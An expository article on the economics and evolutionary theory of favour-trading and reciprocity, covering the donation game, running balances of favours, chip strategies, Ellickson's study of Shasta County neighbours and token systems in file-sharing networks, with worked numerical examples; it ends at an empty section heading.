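# Indirect reciprocity and favour-trading: when communities of mutual giving are stable

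## Giving, repayment and what "stable" means

People regularly give up time, effort or the use of their belongings to help others, as when they mind a neighbour's children, lend a ladder or read a colleague's draft. In favour-trading, the person who received the help returns it later, with no contract or fixed date. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from someone else, who has learned what the giver did for others. Economists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists who study such giving start from the same difficulty. The giver loses something now for an uncertain return, while a person who takes help without ever giving any avoids that loss. Communities of mutual giving exist anyway. Whether one lasts depends largely on how likely its members are to deal with each other again and on what they can find out about one another's past conduct.

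### The donation game

Game theorists reduce the problem to the donation game, in which one person may pay a cost c to give another a benefit b, with b greater than c. Let b be 3 and c be 1: an evening of babysitting costs the sitter one unit and is worth three to parents who would otherwise miss a wedding. In the two-sided version that LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, analyse, both people decide at once whether to help. If Ann and Ben play it, Ann's payoffs are these:

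| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps | 2 | −1 |
| Ann refuses | 3 | 0 |

If Ben helps, Ann gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If he refuses, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Either way, she is better off by 1 if she refuses, because she saves the cost of helping. The same is true for Ben, so in a single meeting both refuse and get 0, although each could have had 2 if both had helped. The game is therefore a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between what is best for each person and what is best for both.

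The same thing happens in a large population where successful behaviour spreads by inheritance or imitation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the payoffs for a group in which everyone meets everyone else. With 50 helpers and 50 refusers, b = 3 and c = 1, a helper averages about 0.48 per meeting and a refuser about 1.52. Helpers therefore become rarer until none are left, and the group's average payoff falls to zero.

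### Meeting again

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a solution in 1971. If the same two individuals meet repeatedly, help given now can bring help later. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton turned the idea into a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, Rapoport and Chammah had already briefly mentioned tit-for-tat, the strategy that became famous with this game, in a 1965 book on experiments with pairs of university students.

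A person who plays tit-for-tat helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the partner did last time. Suppose Ben plays this way, and suppose that after every meeting there is a probability w that he and Ann meet again. When Ann helps, she pays c now. In exchange Ben will help her next time instead of refusing, which is worth b to her if there is a next time. On average her help brings back w times b, so it pays exactly when wb > c, that is, when

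w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another meeting must exceed one third. The argument covers every plan Ann might form, because each time she helps, she gives up 1 now for a chance w of receiving 3 at the next meeting. The expected totals agree. The expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − w), so at w = 0.5 Ann expects two meetings and earns 4 by always helping, against 3 by always refusing (Ben's first favour, then nothing). At w = 0.2 she expects 1.25 meetings, and helping earns 2.5 against the same 3. If Ben instead stopped helping for good after one refusal, the threshold would be the same, because Ann would still be comparing one free favour with a stream of exchanges. Nowak calls this mechanism direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me or because you will be able to help me.

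The derivation works only if Ann and Ben never know that a meeting is their last. If both knew that they would meet exactly ten times, neither would have a reason to help at the tenth meeting. Both would then refuse at the tenth whatever happened at the ninth, so neither would have a reason to help at the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first.

The value of a future favour also depends on how much a person cares about the next meeting. Economists express this with a discount factor δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person puts on the next period relative to this one. Someone with δ = 0.9 per month values a favour worth 3 next month at 2.7 today. Uncertainty and impatience both shrink the return, so the condition becomes wδ > c/b. If c/b is a third, a pair with w = 0.5 satisfies the condition when both are perfectly patient, but not when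 δ = 0.6, because wδ is then only 0.3. Longer gaps between meetings also reduce the weight on the next favour. Two people with a monthly δ of 0.9 who are certain to meet every month easily satisfy the condition. If they are certain to meet only once a year, the weight falls to 0.9 to the twelfth power, about 0.28, and helping is no longer worthwhile.

Some animals do make their help depend on past help. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues with 32 pairs of flycatchers, small birds that band together to drive owls away from their nests. Each pair could help neighbours who had helped them before or neighbours who had not. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at home, and none went to the neighbours who had not helped them. This is good evidence of conditional help, but it does not test the inequality, which would require measuring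 b, c and w.

### Routes and records

After Ann helps Ben, help may return to her in three ways, which *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) combines in one model. In direct reciprocity, Ben helps her later. In indirect reciprocity, Carla, who saw the good deed or heard of it, helps her. In generalized reciprocity, Ben helps Dan, who helps somebody else in turn, until some of the help reaches Ann. In the model, people meet in random pairs, and everyone thinks of everyone else as either good or bad and helps those they think good. My opinion of Ann depends on how she treated me under direct reciprocity, on how she treated others under indirect reciprocity, and on how my latest partner treated me, whoever that was, under generalized reciprocity.

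These sources of opinion can conflict. Ben may always have been kind to Ann, but she may have seen him refuse several other people. She would help him if she went by her own experience, but not if she went by how he treats others.

Giving can be an equilibrium along each route, under different conditions. For repayment by the same person, and equally for passing help on, the condition is the familiar one: the chance that the same two people meet again must exceed c/b. For indirect reciprocity Pal and colleagues derive

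w > c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)),

where ε is the probability that an onlooker mistakes help for refusal or the reverse. In a group of 50, with b = 3, c = 1 and one observation in a hundred mistaken, the threshold drops from a third to about 1 per cent. The reason is that 48 onlookers can repay a favour whose recipient never meets the giver again. Bad information destroys this advantage. If onlookers err a third of the time, the threshold is back at one third, and if they err 35 per cent of the time, even the certainty of meeting again is not enough.

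Repayment along any route requires some memory of the past, and people keep three main kinds of record. One is a favour balance, meaning favours given minus favours received. Two neighbours who feed each other's cats during holidays usually have a rough idea of who is ahead. Another is a token, which a person earns by giving help and spends to receive it, such as the coupons that parents in a babysitting circle hand over for each hour. The third is reputation, as when a colleague who always reads other people's drafts finds readers for her own. Passing help on requires the least memory, only of how the last person behaved.

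Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the money. The comparison shows why a third party can repay a favour, but receiving help uses up tokens and does not necessarily use up reputation. A parent who exchanges coupons for an evening's babysitting has fewer coupons afterwards, whereas a colleague does not lose her good name by having a draft read. Tokens therefore limit how much a person can take before giving again, which a reputation for past help does not necessarily do.

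### Four meanings of "stable"

Writers on reciprocity use "stable" in at least four senses, and a pattern of giving can be stable in one sense but not in another.

In game theory, "stable" usually means that a set of strategies is in equilibrium, so no one can gain by changing their own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. If Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, they are in equilibrium when w > c/b.

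Evolutionary biologists are more interested in what happens when a few members of a population behave differently and others may copy them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it earns more than any rare alternative. Tit-for-tat passes this test against people who always refuse when w > c/b, and Nowak uses the term for that comparison. It fails against people who always help, because where nobody refuses, unconditional helpers and tit-for-tat players behave identically and earn the same. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common by luck, even though nobody gains by leaving the tit-for-tat equilibrium, and refusers can then exploit them. In simulations by Pal and colleagues, populations that repaid favours directly similarly gave way to people who helped just as much by passing help on, with no difference in payoff to stop the change, and refusers then took over.

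A third sense is recovery, meaning that giving resumes after a mistake. Tit-for-tat does badly here. Suppose both have been helping and Ann forgets once, at the fifth meeting. At the sixth, Ben copies her refusal while she copies his help. At the seventh they swap roles, and so on. Each now averages 1 per meeting instead of 2, until another slip ends the pattern, possibly leaving both refusing. Nowak describes a generous version of tit-for-tat, whose players still help after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here. A partner who forgives too often removes the reason to help. If Ben forgives with probability q, Ann's help raises his chance of helping next time only from q to 1, so helping is worthwhile for her only if w(1 − q)b is at least c. At w = 0.9 Ben can forgive up to 63 per cent of refusals, and at w = 0.5 only a third.

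Another way to recover is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which people repeat their last move if it went well and change it if it did not. After Ann's slip she has 3 and repeats her refusal, while Ben has −1 and switches to refusing. Both then get 0 and switch, so from the next meeting they help each other again. The repair is quick, but someone who always refuses can exploit it at every second meeting, because the other person keeps returning to help. Helping beats constant refusal against a win-stay, lose-shift partner only if w > c/(b − c), which is one half here instead of one third. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively for strategies that reach full cooperation with a partner using the same strategy and never let the other player come out ahead. They named one of those they found CAPRI, after its rules: cooperate, accept,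 punish, recover, and defect otherwise. Tit-for-tat lacks the "accept" rule, under which someone who has refused by mistake takes the partner's refusal in return without retaliating.

In the last sense, "stable" means that balances of favours are bounded, so that they keep returning to zero in finite expected time and do not spread out without limit. Two friends who never refuse each other recover from any slip at once, but if chance decides which of them needs help, nothing keeps their balance near zero. After a hundred favours, with each friend equally likely to be in need each time, one will typically have given about ten more than the other, which may trouble them if either is keeping count.

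### Refusal is stable too

Neither equilibrium nor evolutionary stability implies that a behaviour is good. If everyone always refuses, a person who starts to help loses c and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is an equilibrium. Rare helpers do not spread in it either. A lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 at the first meeting with each partner and gains nothing afterwards, while the refusers around them get 0. This holds even at w = 0.99. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, state the result generally: without kinship, reciprocal altruism can be evolutionarily stable and still be unable to invade a population of non-cooperators. They also find that a little reciprocity greatly lowers the degree of kinship at which cooperation spreads. In their model, kinship means that like meets like more often than by chance, so a few helpers can meet each other.

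In a population that mixes at random, whether tit-for-tat players do better than refusers depends on their initial share. With b = 3 and c = 1, they out-earn refusers once their share exceeds (1 − w)/(2w). This threshold is about 6 per cent at w = 0.9, half at w = 0.5, and three quarters at w = 0.4, which still satisfies w > c/b. Nowak calls a strategy risk-dominant if it wins from the larger range of starting shares, and tit-for-tat is risk-dominant here only when w is above one half.

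The same split appears in simulations where people copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, which includes runs with benefits three times the cost, strategies cluster either near "always refuse" or in a narrow range of conditional giving, where people nearly always return help and forgive refusals to varying degrees. Pal and colleagues simulated populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1, so direct reciprocity could support giving whenever the chance of meeting again exceeded 0.2. Populations limited to direct reciprocity still mostly refused when that chance was 0.5, but mostly helped when it was 0.99.

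## A running balance of favours between two people

Tit-for-tat works only if Ann knows when Ben has refused to help her. In the donation game she always knows, because both players can help at every meeting. In everyday life, chances to help come irregularly, and often only the person who has one knows about it. If Ann asks Ben to mind her son on Thursday and he says he is busy, she can't tell whether he is or whether he just doesn't want to do it.

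In a 2001 model by the economist Markus Möbius, two people get opportunities to do each other favours at random moments, and neither can see the other's opportunities. When Ann receives no favour, she does not know whether Ben had no opportunity to help or chose not to, so she never sees a refusal that she could respond to by refusing him in turn.

Ann cannot be sure that Ben is shirking, however long she waits. Suppose Ben has a one-in-four chance of being able to help in each period, and always helps when he can. Ann still has a 6 per cent chance of getting nothing from him in any ten periods. If she drops anyone who has done nothing for that long, she will sooner or later drop an honest friend, but if she never drops anyone, Ben can stop helping altogether and keep receiving her favours.

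### Möbius's rule

Möbius's solution is to count favours and ignore excuses. Let k be Ann's balance with Ben, the number of favours she has given him minus the number he has given her. Samuelson and Stacchetti (2017) state the rule in *Even up* using a fixed limit K. Ann helps whenever she can as long as k is below K, and Ben helps whenever he can as long as k is above −K. With K = 2, once Ann is two favours ahead, she does nothing more for Ben until he does her a favour.

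Ann never has to judge whether Ben is telling the truth when he says he is busy, because his balance stays the same either way. Lying still hurts him, even if she never finds out, because each favour he withholds leaves him one step nearer to the point at which she stops helping than if he had done it.

### A worked example

Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, study a version of the model that runs in separate periods. A player who receives a dollar can keep it or give it to the other player, who values it more. In the terms of the donation game, in each period either Ann can help Ben, Ben can help Ann, or neither can help, and the first two are equally likely. Suppose the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Let K be 1, so neither can get more than one favour ahead.

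Suppose first that both can see who is able to help. They can then agree to help every time and to stop for good after a single refusal. Each gains 3 a quarter of the time and loses 1 a quarter of the time, an average net gain of 1/2 per period. The gains from the next period onwards are worth δ/(2(1 − δ)) today. Helping is worthwhile if this is at least 1, the loss from helping now, so δ must be at least 2/3.

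Now suppose that each sees only their own opportunities, and that they follow Möbius's rule. Let V₋₁, V₀ and V₁ be everything Ann can expect from the relationship, discounted to the present, when she is one favour behind, level, and one favour ahead. She works this out before anyone learns who can help in the current period. Then

V₋₁ = ¼(−1 + δV₀) + ¾δV₋₁

V₀ = ¼(−1 + δV₁) + ¼(3 + δV₋₁) + ½δV₀

V₁ = ¼(3 + δV₀) + ¾δV₁

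When Ann is one favour behind, Ben stops helping her. She has a 1/4 chance of being able to do him a favour, which lowers her payoff by 1 and makes them level. Otherwise she stays one behind. When they are level, either may help the other. When she is one favour ahead, she stops helping, and only a favour from Ben can change the balance.

A favour costs Ann 1 now and moves her up one step next period, so it is worth doing if the step is worth at least 1 after discounting. There are two steps to check. Call the value of clearing a debt D = V₀ − V₋₁, and the value of going ahead E = V₁ − V₀. Subtracting the equations from one another gives

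D = ¾ + ½δD + ¼δE

E = ¼ + ½δE + ¼δD

and solving these two gives

D = (12 − 5δ) / ((4 − 3δ)(4 − δ))

E = (4 + δ) / ((4 − 3δ)(4 − δ)).

D is always larger than E, so the harder thing to get people to do is to go ahead. They will do it if δE is at least 1, which simplifies to δ² − 10δ + 8 ≤ 0, or

δ ≥ 5 − √17 ≈ 0.88.

Hidden opportunities raise the patience the pair needs from 0.67 to 0.88, so the rule only just works at δ = 0.9. At that level of patience, V₋₁ is 1.69, V₀ is 3.55 and V₁ is 4.76. If Ann does a favour when the balance is zero, it costs her 1 and she gains 1.22 next period, which is worth 1.09 today. At the start she expects 3.55 from the relationship, compared with the 5 she could expect if both could see every opportunity.

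Repaying a favour takes less patience than doing one when the two are level. Someone who is behind will help if δ is at least 0.72, provided that both keep to the rule afterwards. If Ann is behind, repaying Ben restores her access to his help. When they are level she already has that access, and helping him only protects her against losing it later.

### How much credit two people can give each other

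The balance moves up from any level to the next with a chance of 1/4 per period, and back down with the same chance. Over a long time it must cross each step about equally often in both directions, so it spends the same share of time at each of its 2K + 1 possible values. The pair wastes a favour only when someone who is K ahead gets a chance to help. One of the two is K ahead for 2/(2K + 1) of the time, and half of the opportunities that come up then fall to that person. The pair therefore loses 1/(2K + 1) of favours, which is a third when K = 1 and about 5 per cent when K = 10.

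This is an argument for a generous limit, but a generous limit weakens the reason to help. Imagine two versions of Ann with exactly the same luck, one of them a favour further ahead. They give and receive the same favours until one of two things happens. If the poorer Ann is at −K when Ben gets a chance to help, he helps only the richer one, who gains 3. If the richer Ann is at K when she gets a chance to help, only the poorer one helps, and she loses 1. Either way, their balances are then equal and stay equal. An extra credit therefore benefits Ann exactly once, through a favour worth 3 or an exemption worth 1.

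For a perfectly patient person, the value of a credit depends only on which of these is likely to come first. Someone close to K will probably get the exemption. In this example, Olszewski and Safronov's formula values the last credit, which takes a person from K − 1 to K, at 1 + 2/(2K + 1). That is 1.67 for K = 1, 1.40 for K = 2 and 1.29 for K = 3. The value is always more than the cost of 1, but the margin shrinks as K grows. The payoff also comes later, because the balance has further to move, so when K is large even slight impatience makes the last credit worth less than it costs.

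Only this last credit matters for whether the rule holds, since all the others are worth more. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, solves the value equations exactly for every δ. In the example, the solution gives these minimum levels of patience:

| Limit K | Share of favours lost | Lowest δ at which people keep to the rule |
|---|---|---|
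| 1 | 1/3 | 0.877 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.962 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 0.989 |

Two people with δ = 0.95 would both be better off if they could trust each other with a limit of 2, but at that limit neither would do the second favour in a row.

Less patient people can still take strict turns, so that whoever helped last does nothing until the other has helped. In the example, this works when δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as when opportunities are visible, but half of all opportunities for favours are missed. Kawahara reports that Möbius concentrated on a version with only one chip, and showed that it could sustain cooperation on a network whose members rarely deal with each other and so can extend each other little credit.

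### Debts that shrink

The one-for-one rule rewards people unevenly. Whoever does a favour gives up 1. At δ = 0.9, Ben gets future benefits worth 1.67 today by repaying a favour, though he would have repaid for much less, and Ann gets 1.09 by doing a favour that puts her ahead. At δ = 0.85, repaying would bring 1.44 and going ahead only 0.90, so nobody starts. A better system would move some of the reward from the person who repays to the person who goes ahead.

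Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, look for the best system of this kind. They let the number of future favours that a favour earns depend on how much credit each person already has, and they let credit grow or shrink with time. Together, these changes allow considerably higher payoffs than one-for-one exchange. In the best equilibria, a favour earns fewer future favours as a person's credit rises. After a period without favours, the position of the person who is behind improves, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness. An earlier version of the paper (Hopenhayn and Hauser 2004, *Trading favors*) had already found that the two people's prospects converge after such a period. In the best equilibria, the two also never reach a point where both would gain by cancelling the account and starting again.

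Forgiveness can help, even though Ann seems to have less reason to do Ben a favour if she knows that his debt will fade. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) explain why in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, using a model where favours can be any size. A player who receives income can send all or part of it to the other, and it grows on the way, though the transfer sometimes fails. Suppose Ann has just helped Ben. If Ben receives income in the next period, he owes her all of it. After a period in which neither gives anything, a smaller amount will clear the debt, and after a second such period the amount is smaller still.

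The shrinking debt gives Ann a reason to keep helping while she is ahead. Under Möbius's rule with K = 1 she has none, because her balance cannot go any higher. But if her claim shrinks in every period that looks empty, she loses part of it by hiding an opportunity. She therefore sends part of her income to Ben to protect her claim. Both people now give, the debtor everything and the creditor less. For an intermediate range of δ, where K = 1 is the best that one-for-one exchange can do, this arrangement gives the pair a strictly higher total.

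A running balance depends on favours being divisible. Ann can offer Ben half an hour in his garden instead of an hour, but driving him halfway to the airport would not help him. The pair also gain less than they would if every favour were visible.

Another approach is to punish both people whenever a period passes without a favour. Ann and Ben might agree that after any such empty period there is some chance that they will stop seeing each other. This gives both a strong reason to help, but it also punishes them when neither could. In the running example it fails completely. To deter someone from hiding an opportunity, each of them has to lose at least 1 from an empty period. Half of all periods are empty even if both are honest, so each person loses at least 1/2 per period on average, which is everything they gain from the relationship. If instead each could help in 40 per cent of periods,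 only a fifth of periods would be empty. Each person would then lose 0.2 per period out of a gain of 0.8, and sufficiently patient people would do well. Similarly, in Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's model, joint punishment supports no cooperation when empty periods are common and transfers often fail, but does better than trading favours when empty periods are rare enough.

The two approaches can also be combined. In what Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell call a honeymoon, both people begin by giving as much as they can. If one helps in the first period, they then trade favours with shrinking debts. If neither does, they risk breaking up. For many parameter values, this works better than trading favours from the start, because in the first period neither has debts yet, so neither has a reason to hold back.

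### Chips, and what very patient people can achieve

Olszewski and Safronov describe the one-for-one rule in terms of chips, and economists call it a chip strategy. Each person starts with K chips and hands one over for each favour they receive. Anyone with no chips left receives no favours until they earn one. The chips need not be physical, since Ann always holds K + k of them. Olszewski and Safronov describe Möbius's original version as somewhat harsher, because cooperation broke down once a player had issued a certain number of chips, whereas here a player can always earn one back. Ann can spend her chips only on Ben, unlike the tokens of a babysitting circle.

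Their main result is that this simple system loses almost no favours if both people are patient enough. As shown above, for any given K, the last credit is worth more than 1 to a perfectly patient person. It is therefore also worth more than 1 to anyone whose δ is close enough to 1, so both people will keep to the rule, and the pair loses a share 1/(2K + 1) of its favours. Choosing K = 50 keeps the loss below 1 per cent, provided δ is close enough to 1 for that K. The result also holds if a person's ability to help persists over time, as when a broken leg keeps Ben from helping anyone for two months.

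This result holds only for two people in symmetric positions, each of whom either has an opportunity to help or does not. Suppose that Ann can help in 30 per cent of periods and Ben in only 20 per cent. Since the balance always stays between −K and K, the two must help equally often in the long run. Ann can therefore help in at most 20 per cent of periods, and she must pass up at least a third of her opportunities however large K is. Olszewski and Safronov propose a lottery that both can see. If each of Ann's favours earns her a chip with a probability of two thirds, chips flow at the same rate in both directions and she can use nearly all her opportunities.

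A lottery does not always help when favours differ in their burden on the giver or benefit to the receiver and only one person knows by how much. A single rate per favour is then too crude, because Ben earns the same for a lift that was on his way as for one that took up his evening. Olszewski and Safronov give an example with more than two types in which one-for-one chips do no better than no cooperation, and lotteries recover only part of the possible gain. In a companion paper, they construct more complicated chip strategies that handle any number of types.

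Favours between two people can also harm others. Olszewski and Safronov apply the same strategies to two bidders in repeated auctions. The bidder who values the object less lets the other buy it at a low price and earns a chip in return. This exchange of favours reduces what the seller earns.

Kawahara shows that the loss shrinks slowly as δ approaches 1, in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ. In the running example, the pair loses about √(1 − δ) of the possible gain. At δ = 0.99 that is a tenth, with a limit of K = 4. Reducing it to a hundredth would require δ = 0.9999, which allows a limit of about 44. If a period is a week, a person with δ = 0.99 values a favour a year from now at 59 per cent of its value today, and one with δ = 0.9999 at more than 99 per cent. Few people are that patient, so friends who keep a strict account of hidden favours will probably miss out on some of those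 favours.

The square root arises because the balance moves at random. After T periods, a balance without a limit has typically wandered about √T steps from where it started. A person with a discount factor of δ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods, in which the balance wanders about 1/√(1 − δ) steps. If the limit K were much larger than that, someone well ahead would not expect to fall to −K soon enough to care, and would stop helping. K can therefore grow only in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), and the share of favours lost, 1/(2K + 1), shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − δ).

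Kawahara proves that no equilibrium in which people act only on what both have seen can make the loss disappear faster than a simple running balance does, and that some loss remains for every δ below 1. Shrinking debts and changing prices can reduce the loss at a given δ, but it still falls only at the square-root rate as δ approaches 1. When neither person helps, it is always possible that neither could, so any reward or punishment sometimes falls on people who did nothing to deserve it.

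### Settling up among neighbours

The law professor Robert Ellickson interviewed landowners in Shasta County, in rural northern California, about how they settled disputes over stray cattle. The law there distinguishes between "open range", where a rancher is mostly not liable for damage by cattle that wander on to unfenced land, and "closed range", where he is. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase & Cattle*, found that the distinction made no difference to how neighbours dealt with each other. Almost everyone thought that an owner should look after his animals, and that the neighbours should put up with minor damage from an occasional stray. Ranchers who found another person's cow in their herd often fed it for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked the owner to pay them back.

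This rested on what Ellickson calls mental accounts. Neighbours dealt with each other over water, fence repairs, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department as well as cattle, and most of them expected to go on doing so. A farmer could accept damage to his field from a rancher's cattle if he owed the rancher something over water. Only the total had to be roughly in balance. Putting everything in one account makes sense in terms of Möbius's model because opportunities to help come more often, so impatience matters less.

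One rancher, Larry Brennan, lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of his neighbour Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his barn, but Brennan declined. He thought he should not have stacked the bales in an unfenced place, and he also believed that having Ellis in his debt would give him more influence over Ellis's future behaviour. In the worked example, V₁ is larger than V₀ for a similar reason. However, a credit is useful only as far as the debtor wants to stay on good terms, and other residents found Ellis quite indifferent to what they thought of him.

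When an account got too far out of balance, people took measured steps to "get even". They began with gossip, which was usually enough. One resident spread word that a cattle owner had been rude when he came to collect his animals, and got an apology. If gossip failed, some drove the cattle somewhere that made fetching them a nuisance. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot one, although this is a crime in California. Lawsuits were much rarer, and in most years nobody in the county filed one over damage by stray livestock. Ellickson found two cases in which the victim had gone to a lawyer, and neighbours described the people involved in both as "bad apples" or "odd ducks".

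Neighbours were also reluctant to settle in cash. If your goat ate a neighbour's tomatoes, the proper thing was to help replant them. Kevin O'Hara, whose cattle had destroyed less than $100 worth of corn, had to work hard to persuade his neighbour to take the money. Many decades earlier, another rancher's father had paid for damage, and other cattlemen told him off for setting a bad precedent.

Ellickson returned to these neighbours in a 1991 book, which describes what Samuelson and Stacchetti call an "even up" policy. As long as the balance is not too far from even, neighbours make no payments and do whatever is best for the two of them together. If it strays too far, one of them restores it with a payment or similar transfer. When one fails to do their part, the other responds, mostly by withholding costly favours until the two are even again.

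This resembles Möbius's rule in that people keep a rough count and tolerate a limited imbalance. But Ellickson's evidence comes from interviews. He did not measure anyone's balance over time, and his respondents never stated a general formula for how a neighbour should behave, so it is hard to say whether they had anything like a fixed K. In laboratory versions of the game, some people also keep net tallies of favours, but simpler strategies are more common. Ellickson's neighbours also had visible evidence that Möbius's players lack, since it is hard to hide a cow in someone else's field, a broken fence or a failure to turn up for a controlled burn.

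### When both can see the opportunities

Samuelson and Stacchetti assume that both people see every opportunity to do a favour. They grant that private information is often important, but argue that people who know each other well can usually tell what the other could have done. In their model, a "project" comes up from time to time that would cost one person and benefit the other, with costs and benefits that vary at random. They ask when people repay each other with money and when with better treatment later.

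Suppose first that the two people cannot pay each other. They can agree to carry out every project that is not too demanding, and to stop cooperating if either refuses. They can do better still by promising more favourable treatment afterwards to whoever takes on an especially demanding project. But if Ben makes it up to Ann by excusing her from later favours, he gives up benefits worth 3 to him to spare her a burden of 1. Some demanding projects are not worth this much waste, so the pair turns them down even though a large enough promise would have made them possible.

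Now let either person make a voluntary, unenforceable payment after seeing what the other has done. In the running example with visible opportunities and δ = 0.8, the future of the relationship is worth 0.8/(2 × 0.2) = 2 to each person, and they do all the ordinary favours without payment. One day Ben has to go into hospital and asks Ann to look after his children for a week, which would cost her 3 and is worth 6 to him. Suppose that such requests are too rare to change the other figures. Without a payment Ann would refuse, because helping costs her 3 and the relationship she would lose is worth only 2. If Ben pays her 1.5 afterwards, her net cost is 1.5 and she agrees. Ben does pay, because otherwise he would lose 2. Since each will give up as much as 2 to keep the relationship, the pair can manage any worthwhile favour that costs up to 4.

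In equilibria of this kind, the two can pay each other in every period but rarely do, as in Shasta County. They pay only when an expensive project comes up, then go on as before. They never have to distort future favours to reward past ones, so from any point on they do what is best for the two of them together. Samuelson and Stacchetti prove that this holds however unequally the two share the gains.

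The model fits the neighbours well but not completely. In the model, one expensive project triggers a payment, and people do not have to keep a running count. Ellickson's neighbours did keep count, and they paid when small things had added up. Samuelson and Stacchetti also consider what happens if each further dollar is worth less to the person who gets it, which makes money a less effective way to compensate someone. People then make payments in every period, so the dislike of money in Shasta County must have had another source. Ellickson's explanation is that the neighbours took a cash settlement as a sign of an unneighbourly relationship. In another extension, the two people do not yet know what sorts of projects to expect, so they begin with cheap favours and move on to expensive ones if what they learn is encouraging.

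If Ann and Ben cannot see each other's opportunities to do favours, the balance is their only evidence of refusals, and they have to stop helping at the limit even if both have been honest. If they can see them, each can respond to an actual refusal and has no reason to stop until one happens. At δ = 0.8, a pair with visible opportunities does every ordinary favour, while a pair with hidden opportunities who exchange favours one for one can only take strict turns, and so loses half of the favours. When opportunities are visible, it also doesn't matter who is ahead. Even if luck has put Ann thirty favours in front, she still gives up only 1 by doing the next favour, and would lose a relationship worth 2 by refusing.

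## Tokens that circulate in a group

If Ben owes Ann a favour, only Ben can repay it. When he is away, she can't use the debt to get a lift from another neighbour who is free to drive her. If the group uses tokens, Ann earns one by helping any member and can exchange it for help from any other member.

Tokens also require much less bookkeeping. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs, each with its own balance, but only 50 people whose tokens need counting. With tokens, many debts cancel. Suppose Ann helps Ben, Ben helps Carla, and Carla helps Ann. If each pair followed Möbius's rule with a limit of one, all three pairs would now be at the limit, and Ann could not help Ben again until he had done something for her. With tokens, each of them has earned one and spent one, so they all have as many as they started with.

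### Money as memory

Ann holds the number of tokens she began with, plus one for each favour she has given and minus one for each she has received. A member who has given a hundred favours and received a hundred holds as many tokens as one who has done neither. Nobody can tell from Ann's tokens whom she helped, how long ago, or how many people she turned away. If she has none left, she may be a shirker, or she may have needed a lot of help this year.

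In *Money Is Memory* (1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota compared money with a complete record, in which people could look up the past dealings of everyone they meet, and of everyone those people have dealt with. He showed that whatever a group can achieve with money that is worthless in itself, it could also achieve with such a record. In that sense money is a simple form of memory. A full record can sometimes achieve more, because it would let people keep helping a neighbour who had always helped when she could but had been unlucky. If the group relied only on tokens, it would refuse her once she ran out, just as it would refuse someone who had shirked.

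Often no one keeps a record of who did what. *Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (Xu, van der Schaar and Zame, 2018) discusses networks of many thousands of strangers who share files, with no central authority to log their actions. Members of such a network can still use tokens, because each only has to count their own.

### One member asks, others volunteer

The standard model of such a group comes from Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* ("scrip" means tokens). They wanted to reduce free riding on file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, where almost 70 per cent of users shared no files.

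In each round, a randomly chosen member wants a favour, which she can get only if she has a token. Each of the other members is able to help with some fixed probability, since people may be busy or may lack the file she wants. Those who are able decide whether to volunteer, and a randomly chosen volunteer helps at a cost of c. The asker gains b and pays one token, a price that never changes. Members value tokens only for the help they buy. Rounds come faster in larger groups, so each member asks equally often regardless of group size.

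The only decision is whether to volunteer. Suppose Ann holds six tokens and has a chance to earn a seventh. She can think of the seventh as a reserve, and go on earning and spending the other six as she would have done without it. The reserve makes a difference only on the day when she has spent all the others and wants another favour. Working now costs her c today and brings her b on that day. If J is the time until then, the seventh token is worth earning when

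c ≤ b × (the average of δ^J).

The more tokens Ann already has, the longer it will be before she needs an extra one, and the less it is worth to her today. At some point it is worth less than c, so she works only while she holds fewer than a certain number of tokens. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, prove this rule for members who differ in their costs, benefits and patience, each with their own threshold.

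Take b = 3 and c = 1 again. Suppose that each member wants a favour once a month on average, that the monthly δ is 0.95, and that a member who is willing to work earns tokens as fast as she spends them. A seventh token is then worth 1.07 to Ann today and an eighth only 0.87, so with c = 1 she works until she has seven.

Friedman and colleagues show that if the members are patient enough and the group is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows such a threshold. Even a member who could see everyone else's tokens and the whole history of the group would gain almost nothing by using that information. Refusal by everyone is also an equilibrium, as in the donation game, because there is no reason to earn a token that nobody will work for.

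### Too few tokens and too many

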